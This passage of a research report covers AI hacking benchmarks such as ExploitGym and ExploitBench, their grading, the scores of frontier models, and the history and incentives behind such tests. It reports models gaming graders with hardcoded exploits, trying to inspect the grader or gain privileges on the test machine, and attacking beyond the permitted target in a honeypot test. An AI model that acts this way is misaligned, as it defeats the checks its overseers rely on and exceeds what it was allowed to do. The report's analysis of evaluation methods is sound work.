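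Wang and colleagues criticise earlier exploit-writing systems for relying on strong assumptions, such as disabled defences. Their own main results also come from tests with defences disabled, but they measured the effect of enabling them. The defences stopped 71% of the Mythos Preview attacks that had succeeded without them, and 83% of GPT-5.5's.

Lee and Brumley object that ExploitGym depends on an AI judge, which could be biased or wrong. The judge only considers a model's work after the model has captured the secret, which limits the effect of its errors. Human experts checked 58 cases. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Both of Opus 4.6's mistakes favoured the attacker, and it was the only judge of Mythos Preview's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

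The highest possible score on ExploitGym is also unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and the researchers have no working exploit for many of the others. Across all their experiments, including some that ran for six hours, models solved 239 tasks. Mythos Preview was still solving new ones after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

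ExploitGym shares several researchers with earlier work on automated hacking. Dawn Song co-wrote the 2008 study that generated exploits from patches. Shoshitaishvili worked on both Mechanical Phish and ARVO. Nico Schiller and Thorsten Holz were among the researchers who reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in 2024 and found many faults. The *ExploitGym* paper also cites AEG and Mayhem.

### ExploitBench: 16 steps to control

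ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with each flaw, rather than whether it succeeds. Seunghyun Lee built it with David Brumley, who co-created Mayhem and now works at both Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd. They chose 41 known flaws in V8 and left its normal defences on.

For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. This is much as in Brumley's 2008 study, where a program used Microsoft's patches to attack computers that had not yet installed them, but the target here, the V8 engine, is far harder. In 2026, Google was offering $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw on a current version, even if the flaw was already public.

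Lee and Brumley divide the route from the flaw to full control into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. Their numbering runs the opposite way from Anthropic's, so tier 1 is the highest. The last two columns show with how many of the 41 flaws each model reached the tier:

| Tier | Steps | What the model must do | How the grader checks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Run the flawed code | Records which lines ran | 41 | 41 |
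| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw | Compares the flawed and fixed versions | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | 4 | Gain limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox | Sets random challenges | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | Read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where the program sits in memory | Sets random challenges | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | Redirect the processor or run code of its choice | Uses an unpredictable address and a random label | 18 | 1 |

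Mythos Preview passed both steps in tier 1 on all 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 redirected the processor once but did not go on to run its own code.

The grader's checks closely resemble those in the 2016 final. To satisfy DARPA's referee, attackers had to put agreed numbers in two registers or return bytes from a secret page. In ExploitBench, they must make the processor jump to a randomly chosen address or return a random number from off-limits memory. An attacker cannot pass either test by claiming success. Brumley knew the 2016 contest's rules well because his company had built the winning system.

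The grader runs each submission three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit for a step only if all three runs pass. Models can submit as often as they like, and they keep credit for each step they pass. Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley preferred a turn limit to a time limit because some companies' models run much more slowly than others.

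Every model had three attempts at each flaw, and the main results use the best of the three. Mythos Preview therefore ran its own code in at least one attempt on each of 18 flaws. On the median one, it succeeded in two of three attempts. An attacker who can retry would care most about the count of 18, but with only one chance, the success rate per attempt would matter more.

Cheng and colleagues also had the test software coach the models, for instance by telling them to continue when they stopped early. With coaching, Mythos Preview used 16 flaws to run its own code, two fewer than without. The researchers count 21 different flaws across its runs with and without coaching. They also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, where it used one flaw to run its own code in an attempt that cost $17.80.

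In its announcement of the benchmark, Bugcrowd gives higher figures for GPT-5.5 than the paper does. Bugcrowd says the model got past V8's sandbox on around 50% of the flaws and ran its own code on two. In the paper, it got past the sandbox on two flaws (5%) in the main condition and on one in each of the other conditions. The 50% may refer to the tier below, limited control inside the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 reached on 20 flaws with Codex and 22 with coaching. The second code execution may come from a later run, since Cheng and colleagues also saw two on the public scoreboard. The paper describes its methods in full, so its figures are safer to use.

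Memorisation is a concern because the flaws are public and some have published exploits. Random addresses break a copied exploit that contains fixed ones, but a model could still reuse a method it remembers. A few cases suggest that Mythos Preview did more than remember. According to Bugcrowd, one of the flaws it exploited has no public exploit. For another flaw, it carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complicated. These cases are good evidence that it can write new exploits, but they don't show how often it does.

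The ExploitBench paper has 13 references, the oldest from 2023, and none is to work on automatic exploit generation from before language models. The paper doesn't mention AEG, Mayhem or the Cyber Grand Challenge, although Brumley helped create the first two and won the third. The older work may still have had an influence, since Brumley knew it firsthand. But a reader who started from the paper would not learn that researchers had been grading machine-written exploits for 15 years.

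ExploitBench covers one part of an attack on one program. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, and it knows exactly which version it is attacking. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as the success rate of real attacks, because an attacker would also need a useful payload, a way to avoid detection and an exploit that works even when the attacker isn't sure which version the target is running.

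### Problems that fuzzers do not have

Unlike a fuzzer, which tries to crash any program it is given, a language model may refuse, give up or look for a shortcut, so a low score may have little to do with skill.

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had arranged for companies to switch off their safety filters. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Testers therefore need to say whether they are measuring what a model can do or what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

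Models also stop too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. Coaching does not reliably fix this. In ExploitBench, it raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained partial control from 13 to 22, but lowered it from 16 to 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Lee and Brumley also searched their records for cheating. Models had submitted 429 attacks that contained a fixed address and would have passed a weaker grader that always used the same memory layout. In 19 other cases, models tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine. None of these attempts earned credit. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, people rather than models had devised the tricks.

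OpenAI has since turned this problem into a test. It gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model attacks anything outside the permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which calls the test the "ExploitGym honeypot" in its table of results, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A benchmark built partly from fuzzing reports is now used to test whether a model respects limits, a question that never arose for the fuzzers.

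### Heelan's experiments with QuickJS

Sean Heelan had been writing exploit generators since 2009. In January 2026, he published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes an experiment with agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

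The hardest scenario combined address randomisation, a strict form of control-flow integrity and a sandbox, among other defences. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but several agents ran in parallel, so the total was closer to $150.

Gollum, a system that Heelan and two colleagues presented in 2019, is the nearest older equivalent. It also attacked interpreters, but it needed a person to supply a way around address randomisation, and it assumed that control-flow integrity was absent. The 2026 agents had to deal with both defences. The two experiments used different flaws and interpreters, so their results can't be compared numerically, but they show that models could handle defences that Gollum could not.

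Heelan points out that QuickJS is at least ten times less complex than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. The exploits also used known gaps in the defences, not new ways of breaking them, and the experiment covered only one flaw, which is too few for a benchmark. Even so, he concluded that the number of exploits a group could produce would soon depend on how much AI computing it could buy, not how many hackers it employed. Four months later, Mythos Preview's results on V8 showed that the method was no longer limited to small interpreters.

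### The newest scores

OpenAI published these figures in the autumn of 2026, except the GPT-6 Cyber figure, which comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The Claude Fable scores are for Mythos, the version of that model with fewer safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 recent V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | | 48.5% | |
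| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 28.4% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | |

OpenAI doesn't explain what its ExploitBench percentages count. The benchmark's public scoreboard includes an average that Epoch AI defines as the share of the 16 steps a model passes. A model could score 78.5% on that measure without running its own code on 78.5% of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% means full control of every flaw on either reading. About four months earlier, the best model had managed 18 of 41 in the main condition.

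OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built the test in the last column from high-severity V8 flaws of June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39%. Part of the drop may be because it had memorised some of the older flaws, but the new test also counts only full code execution, which some of its flaws may not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is too low because the 300-turn limit cut it short. It scored 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

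On ExploitGym, 42.4% would be about 381 of the 898 tasks, more than twice Mythos Preview's 157. Part of the gain could come from longer runs, because OpenAI removed the time limit, although OpenAI says removing it made little difference. Every model in the table except Claude Opus 5 solved more than the 239 tasks that all the original experiments solved between them.

OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model, on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same research software. When a model can already trigger a Linux flaw, turning the crash into an exploit is no longer the severe bottleneck it was in 2014 or 2016.

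Scores like these can inform a release decision but aren't enough to make one. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns new flaws in hardened systems, while both benchmarks mostly use old flaws. Experts therefore also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could use unknown flaws to attack hardened browsers and operating systems, and found that it could. OpenAI launched the model with safeguards that make it refuse to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

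### Models against the older tools

Researchers have sometimes aimed a fuzzer or scanner and a language model at the same code. The model usually found more, but the two sides rarely had equal resources:

| Target | Older tool | With a language model | Equal resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw in SQLite | A fuzzer missed it in 150 CPU-hours | Big Sleep found it | Unknown, as Google gave no comparable figure for the model |
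| One flaw in the video software FFmpeg | Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without noticing | Mythos Preview found it | No |
| 120 known flaws in Java projects | The scanner CodeQL found 27 | IRIS, which adds GPT-4 to CodeQL, found 55 | No, the model was an addition |
| 63 planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge | Ordinary fuzzing found 34 | Seven systems together found 54 | No, and the systems also used fuzzers |

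The two single-flaw cases favour the model, because in both the researchers started from a flaw that a model had found and then reported that fuzzing had missed it. A fair test would also count flaws that a fuzzer found and the model missed. In the SQLite case, Google noted that OSS-Fuzz had never had a proper chance to find the flaw, because one of its fuzz targets did not include the faulty component and another used an old version of it. The 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing were a better test, but a small one by OSS-Fuzz's standards.

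The AI-written fuzz targets give a cleaner comparison, since the same kind of fuzzer does the searching either way. One of them led to a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably existed for two decades and that, according to Google, the existing fuzz targets could not have reached. This shows that better fuzz targets help, but not that only a model could have written them.

Exploit-writing results have to be compared across separate studies. Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 flaws in ordinary programs in ExploitGym, or 21%, while MergePoint, the system used in the 2014 Debian study, produced shells from 1.3% of that study's bugs. The Debian total includes duplicates and many harmless crashes, and MergePoint used far fewer resources on each program, so the true gap is probably smaller, though it is unlikely to disappear.

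Costs are easier to compare, provided failed attempts are counted. GPT-5.5's successful runs in ExploitGym cost an average of $22.99, close to the $21 per exploit in the Debian study, but the $21 included the programs that yielded nothing. Over all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged $34.55 per task. That totals about $31,000, or $259 for each of its 120 successes. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview averaged $204 per attempt. Its 123 attempts in the main condition cost about $25,000, or nearly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited.

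The same caution applies to searching for new flaws. Anthropic said that the run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, and Anthropic said the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings.

The lack of matched computing matters less on the hardest targets. The automatic exploit-writing tools of 2012 to 2016 could not attack a modern browser engine however much computing they had, so they would almost certainly score zero on ExploitBench's V8 flaws. Tools for the Linux kernel, such as FUZE and KOOBE, did exist, but they were made to help experts. The most useful missing experiment is to run a system like Mayhem on ExploitGym's 520 userspace tasks, with the same starting inputs, defences and budget as the models. These tasks involve ordinary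 programs, where such a system could at least compete.

The next table separates what the tests of language models took from the older work and what they added:

| Element | Inherited or new | In the older work | In tests of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Inherited | OSS-Fuzz and syzbot reports | ARVO, CyberGym and ExploitGym |
| Comparing flawed and patched versions | Inherited | The 2008 study of Microsoft patches | CyberGym and ExploitBench |
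| Secrets and chosen addresses as proof of control | Inherited | Capture-the-flag contests and the 2016 final | ExploitGym and ExploitBench |
| People | Inherited | Brumley, Song, Shoshitaishvili and Heelan | The same four |
| Partial credit | Mostly new | The Debian study counted control of the processor separately from working shells | Anthropic's five tiers and ExploitBench's 16 steps |
| A general model as the subject | New | Systems built only to find, exploit or patch flaws | Models that can also refuse, give up, remember an answer or go beyond the permitted target |
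| Release decisions | New | Scores decided prizes and rankings | Results inform who may use a model and with what safeguards |

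## Whether security researchers would have tested language models anyway

The security field supplied the flaws, many of the grading methods and some of the people behind today's hacking tests of language models. But researchers may not run a test even if they know how. DARPA, for example, knew how to score working exploits but didn't score them in its second contest.

The view that security researchers would have tested language models without the AI-risk community combines three claims:

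- Someone in security would have tested whether language models can hack.
- The tests would have come at about the same time.
- The tests would have had the same form and use. Testers would have graded attacks, and AI companies would have set danger thresholds in advance and held back models that crossed them.

The evidence is strong that some test would have existed, mixed on timing, and weak on form and use.

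People worried about advanced AI helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, so without them there might have been different models to test, or none as strong. To keep the question about testing, we compare the real world with one where the same models appear on the same dates, and only the work that people did out of fear of severe harm from AI is missing.

### The argument and its premises

The case for the security field has four premises:

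1. Security researchers already measured how well machines attack.
2. That practice was still alive in 2023, when language models became good enough to be worth testing.
3. Its members had reasons to test the models, and could get access to them.
4. They would have published their results, and people would have acted on them.

The best evidence that security researchers had a practice of testing automated hacking is the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, in which a referee checked machines' attacks on unfamiliar programs. The best objection is that the contest happened only once, perhaps partly because of its cost. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) put the investment in designing the contest at $60 million and said that half of its handmade programs still contained flaws their designers didn't know about.

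By the time language models arrived, such tests had become much cheaper because fuzzing archives held thousands of ready-made flaws. Running the benchmark of 1,507 flaws in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) took a little over $40,000 in model credits and 1,000 hours on graphics processors. A university group can afford that. The high price of the 2016 contest is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers would have tested language models.

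In 2023, security researchers also built PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT, which used language models for penetration testing, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). The developers of HackingBuddyGPT argued that attackers would use language models, so defenders had to prepare by using them too. This is an ordinary security argument that doesn't depend on any view about advanced AI. Another 2023 project, InterCode-CTF, turned puzzles from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon's hacking contest for school students, into a test for language models. DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge the same year.

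The objection is that most of this work didn't measure serious attacks. DARPA's contest accepted crashes as proof of a vulnerability. InterCode-CTF required models to capture flags, but its builders needed only 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. In 2023, security researchers were regularly trying language models on security work and had some easy tests of attack, but nobody in the field had published a plan to measure whether models could exploit hardened software.

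### What prompted the early tests

Meta's CyberSecEval came from security engineers at a company whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) wrote *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* to make language models safer to use as coding assistants. On average, the seven models they tested suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks. For the attack requests, another language model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. This test mostly measures willingness to help, since a model could comply with a request for ransomware but produce code that doesn't run.

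Meta's reasons were partly political. In *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), Meta said the tools would help address risks named in the White House commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies had made that July. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) also discussed the release in the context of government pressure on AI companies. Some of that pressure came from people who feared severe harm from AI, and some from officials with ordinary worries about fraud and national security. Nobody can say how much of CyberSecEval Meta would have built without the first group.

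*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code tests, calls the suite the longest-running of its kind, with three releases by August 2024.

Google's Naptime is a clearer example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates its start to mid-2023, before the UK had an AI Safety Institute and before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework. Glazunov and Brand (2024) wanted to extend their team's search for vulnerabilities, including "unfuzzable" ones that automated tools miss. They chose the name because the system might let them nap while it worked. Fear of AI doesn't appear to have motivated them. But they were building a tool, and they tested models to see how well it worked. A team like this measures models' ability to attack only as far as its own work requires.

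Two academic benchmarks from 2024 show what money from the AI-risk community changed. Open Philanthropy funded Cybench, which came out in August. Cybench cites a 2023 US executive order that called for benchmarks of AI's cybersecurity risks, and it was meant to inform policymakers and AI companies as well as to support penetration testing. But *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024), a public benchmark of hacking puzzles, had already come out on 8 June. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who had earlier led the work on planting flaws to test fuzzers, was a co-author.

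The grant therefore didn't determine whether a public benchmark of this type existed, but it probably did pay for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues compared an NYU task with the highest difficulty rating to a Cybench task that the fastest human team solved in 45 minutes. Cybench's hardest task took the fastest team almost 25 hours. That extra range mattered later, because a benchmark can't measure further progress once models solve all its tasks.

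*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the most openly safety-minded benchmark of the period, presented its tests as an aid to safer deployment and regulation. It appeared in October 2024, when several public alternatives were already available.

CyberGym acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation, which funds an institute called ACTION. The institute's award was $20 million, according to Georgia Tech's *New $20 Million NSF Award Paves the Way for AI Innovation* (2023), and HigherGov lists the Department of Homeland Security and IBM as funding partners. The call for proposals has a 2022 number, so the plan probably predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Fernandez, writing for the University of California, describes an institute led by the security researcher Giovanni Vigna that would build AI agents to detect attacks, identify attackers and respond.

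Security funders were therefore ready to spend heavily on AI before most people had used a chatbot. But the institute's stated goals were defensive, so the funding isn't evidence that they planned to measure AI attackers. The two communities also overlapped there. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, names Dawn Song as head of the institute's Berkeley team and lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about AI risk, among the participants.

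By 2026 the motives of security research and AI safety had become hard to separate. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, calls knowledge of models' exploitation skills essential for AI safety and links the work to earlier studies of dangerous capabilities, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP's authors include Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Mechanical Phish for the 2016 contest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff gave feedback on ExploitGym's design, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments, though the academics on the project controlled the method.

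### ExploitBench and the dispute over Mythos

In Bugcrowd's announcement, David Brumley explained what prompted ExploitBench. One article would call Claude Mythos Preview the end of human application security, and another would call it overhyped. People kept asking for his opinion, so he decided to collect data instead.

Anthropic had started that argument on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and gave the model only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warned that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies released models carelessly. So one of the best tests of AI exploitation exists partly because a company with roots in the AI-risk community said its model was dangerous.

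A similar argument could have started without any such warning. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone and advertised its hacking skills, security professionals would surely have argued about whether the advertising was true. Brumley might then have built the same benchmark. But the argument would have started only after customers, including attackers, had the model.

Lee and Brumley dated their paper 15 May, less than six weeks after the announcement. They could move quickly because V8's flaws were public and Bugcrowd already built hacking exercises for AI models. ExploitBench is therefore strong evidence that security researchers could produce a demanding test soon after someone gave them a reason, but much weaker evidence that they would have found a reason on their own.

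It is unclear whether the results are independent of Anthropic, because two accounts from May 2026 are difficult to reconcile. Lee and Brumley acknowledge receiving credits from Anthropic, but state that they ran all the experiments and that the company had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

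Outsiders can't easily check whether the researchers or Anthropic slanted the results. Brumley said in his talk that a confidentiality agreement covered Mythos Preview, and that its transcripts contained new, working exploits that would be dangerous to publish. The automatic grader limits how much either side could have slanted the results, and anyone can repeat the tests of the public models. But the paper's most important result depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and a researcher who wanted to test the next unreleased model would have reason to stay on good terms with the company.

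### Selling hacking lessons to AI companies

Bugcrowd also sells training environments to AI companies. These are automatically graded exercises that the companies use to improve a model's hacking skills by trial and error. Brumley reported supplying some companies with up to 10,000 environments a month. The exercises include finding flaws, triggering them, patching them and checking new code. One type, called Hijack, rewards a model for taking control of a program.

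To sell such an exercise, Bugcrowd has to be able to tell whether the model succeeded. If it turned the guest book into a Hijack exercise and the grader accepted any crash, the model would learn only to send 200 As. The grader has to check that the model has actually taken control, and Bugcrowd can then use it to count how often a model succeeds. This is the best evidence that somebody would have graded AI exploits for ordinary business reasons.

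The market for these lessons also suggests a different use for the results. A company that buys lessons wants its model to score higher next time. When the model fails, the company would naturally order more exercises of that kind, and Brumley recommends using benchmark results to choose what to teach. A government tester would worry if the same score rose. The market leads companies to measure their models but gives nobody a reason to withhold one that scores well.

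It can also make the measurement less useful. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that AI companies could train on the same environments they use for testing, and set aside no flaws for testing alone. A model that has practised on a flaw no longer faces an unfamiliar task when it is tested on that flaw.

The training market makes it very likely that someone would have graded exploits by now, but it is almost no evidence about whether anyone would have done so in 2023 or 2024. The sales Brumley describes are from 2026, by which time AI companies had plenty of money and models that could benefit from advanced exercises. In 2023 there was probably little demand for exercises in taking over a browser, because no model could do it.

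Brumley's career also shows how much the customer influences what a test rewards. By his account, he designed the scoring for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which gave no credit for exploits because DARPA wanted repairs. A year later, he published ExploitBench.

### Access before release

Anyone with an account can test a released model, so security researchers didn't need the AI-risk community's help to test most models. But only the company that made a model, and testers it chooses, can test it before its release.

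In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained control of a processor register in 29 more cases. This skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently; Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained the model to write exploits.

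An outside researcher who tested every public model in March would therefore have had little warning. Without tests inside the company, customers could have been the first to discover the change.

But a company that doesn't fear an AI catastrophe may still test its product. Software makers employ security teams and worry about lawsuits, angry customers and regulators. Several of the people who tested Mythos Preview were experienced security researchers, including Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on machine learning security at Google. A company with ordinary motives might well have hired them and asked whether its new model could write exploits. It would have had less reason to spend weeks testing, or to delay sales because of the results.

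Worries about misuse have also made some outside testing harder. ExploitGym ran its main tests through company programmes that switch off safety filters for approved security work. When it turned OpenAI's default filters back on, they blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. If AI companies had worried less, they would probably have built weaker filters, and security researchers could have tested released models without asking permission. The AI-risk community helped to create early access for a few approved testers, but it probably also made testing harder for the rest.

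### What security researchers do with results

The easiest part of the argument to defend is that security researchers would have published their tests. They build careers on public results, and CyberGym, Cybench and NYU CTF Bench all released their tasks. The security field was more open with its tests than the organisations that tested models for danger. Zhang and colleagues complained that outsiders could not readily run the hacking tests used by OpenAI and the UK institute, because neither had released them.

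People also acted on the results, mainly by fixing software. While testing agents, CyberGym's builders found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which they reported to the software's developers. They promised to withhold the triggering inputs until a fix was ready or 90 days had passed. This is standard practice in security and developed independently of the AI-risk community.

AI companies also report scores on the CyberGym benchmark, including in the system cards, or model reports, for Claude and for the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. A high score can serve as a warning or as advertising. Chinese companies' use of the benchmark suggests that developers would have published hacking scores even without pressure from the AI-risk community, though they might not have stopped a release because of a high score.

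Security researchers have traditionally favoured releasing attack tools. Although Open Philanthropy funded their research, Zhang and colleagues defended publishing Cybench and its hacking agent by comparing the agent with Metasploit, which is free to both attackers and defenders. They cited earlier work arguing that restricting such tools can do more harm than good, since criminals can get equivalents elsewhere. If AI companies had followed the same tradition, they might have released Mythos Preview to everyone at once.

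However, a security researcher who finds a serious flaw normally keeps it secret until the developer has had time to fix it. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Its researchers compared language models with fuzzers, which had also worried people when they first came into wide use and later became a standard defensive tool. A security company with a model that had found thousands of unfixed flaws could also have decided, for its own reasons, to give the model to defenders first.

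Thresholds set in advance are the hardest part of AI hacking tests to trace to the security field. The field rates the severity of individual flaws and sets deadlines for fixing them, but toolmakers had no custom of announcing that they would restrict a future tool if it reached a certain level of capability. That practice came from AI companies and safety organisations such as METR, which promoted it in 2023. Security researchers might have invented it eventually, but nothing in their earlier work suggests they were about to.

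People in both communities now describe the work as shared. Cheng and colleagues call for more benchmarks from people with deep expertise in the field, and cite ExploitBench and ExploitGym as examples to follow. Lee and Brumley hope their ladder will inform policy on the use of AI in security.

### Where the first company and government tests came from

Computer security had already influenced the AI-risk community years before. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI, came out in February 2018, 18 months after the Cyber Grand Challenge final. It accepted that software could already exploit vulnerabilities by itself, and predicted that AI would make such attacks more capable. It also recommended that AI researchers copy methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which a friendly team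 attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Two of the 26 researchers worked at the security company Endgame.

Two others, Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei, connect the report to an early test of a language model, because both co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code. The paper considered whether criminals could misuse Codex, and concluded from OpenAI's testing that the model did not make malware much easier to develop. Matthew Knight, who ran OpenAI's security, was also a co-author. So people worried about AI risk were already working with a security professional on this problem two years before the wave of public benchmarks.

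OpenAI went further with GPT-4, hiring outside security experts for its March 2023 system card to test whether the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities. They found that it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing exploits. OpenAI also compared the model with existing hacking tools and judged that it did not improve on them. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation whose testing team later became METR, to check whether the model could act and spread by itself.

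The British government recruited from both communities too. In September 2023, the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute announced partnerships with the same testing team and with Trail of Bits, a company that had competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Trail of Bits was to work on risks involving both AI and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues report that the institute later took tasks for its tests from hacking contests, including picoCTF and a contest run by students at New York University.

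Security experts therefore did much of the technical work from the beginning. The AI-risk community mainly created the demand for finding out, before release, whether a general-purpose model was dangerous. That demand might have come from elsewhere. The UK government's intelligence and cybersecurity agencies would have had good reason to test powerful models, though they might have kept the results secret.

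### Estimating the delay

A rough calculation can show how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose that, without the AI-risk community, regular testing of the strongest models' ability to attack would have had a 50% chance of starting on time, a 30% chance of starting a year late and a 20% chance of starting three years late. The expected delay is:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 years

These chances are illustrative, and the 50% chance of no delay depends heavily on counting the security projects as independent. If AI-risk work prompted those projects, removing the community would also remove some of them. The evidence on each is mixed:

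| Project | First results published | Main purpose | Funding or help | Link to AI-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | Safer coding assistants | Meta | Possible, through the White House |
| Naptime | June 2024 | Finding more vulnerabilities | Google | None visible |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Measuring risk, helping penetration testers | Open Philanthropy | Funding |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Measuring AI agents' security skills | National Science Foundation | Slight |
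| ExploitGym | May 2026 | Measuring exploitation | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Part of the stated purpose |
| ExploitBench | May 2026 | Answering the dispute over Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The dispute itself |

Suppose that if AI-risk work did prompt the security projects, the chances of a delay of zero, one and three years would be 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected delay would then be 1.6 years. If *q* is the probability that this is the right description, the overall estimate is:

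expected delay = 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 1.6 × *q* = 0.9 + 0.7*q*

The table suggests a value of *q* between about a third and a half. The lower end seems more reasonable because the earliest projects matter most for timing and have weaker links to AI-risk work than the 2026 benchmarks do. Values of *q* in this range give a delay of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 years, so doubts about independence lengthen the estimate by only a few months.

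The choice of what to count as a test makes a bigger difference. These are again illustrative chances, this time for each of the three claims:

| What would have come late | No delay | One year | Three years | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published test of language models' hacking | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.14 years |
| Regular tests of the strongest models' attacks | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.9 years |
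| Tests before release, with thresholds set in advance | 15% | 35% | 50% | 1.85 years |

Two people who disagree about whether the security field would have tested AI anyway may both be right if one is thinking of the top row and the other of the bottom row.

The averages also depend heavily on the longest delay considered. If the 20% chance in the middle row were of a six-year delay instead of a three-year one, the expected delay would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. For thresholds, the longest delay might be "never", in which case no average makes sense. But the AI-risk community may also have held back some public testing through stricter filters and by hiring people who would otherwise have published. To account for this, moving ten percentage points in the middle row from no delay to a start six months earlier would lower the estimate only to 0.85 years.

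The harm from a year's delay would also have depended on when it happened. If tests like those of GPT-4 had started in March 2024 instead of March 2023, the world would have lost a year of results showing that models were poor at writing exploits. Even a three-year delay would have ended in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although testers would have had little practice and no earlier results for comparison. A 0.9-year delay starting with that announcement would last until about March 2027, months after models had beaten the UK institute's hardened network.
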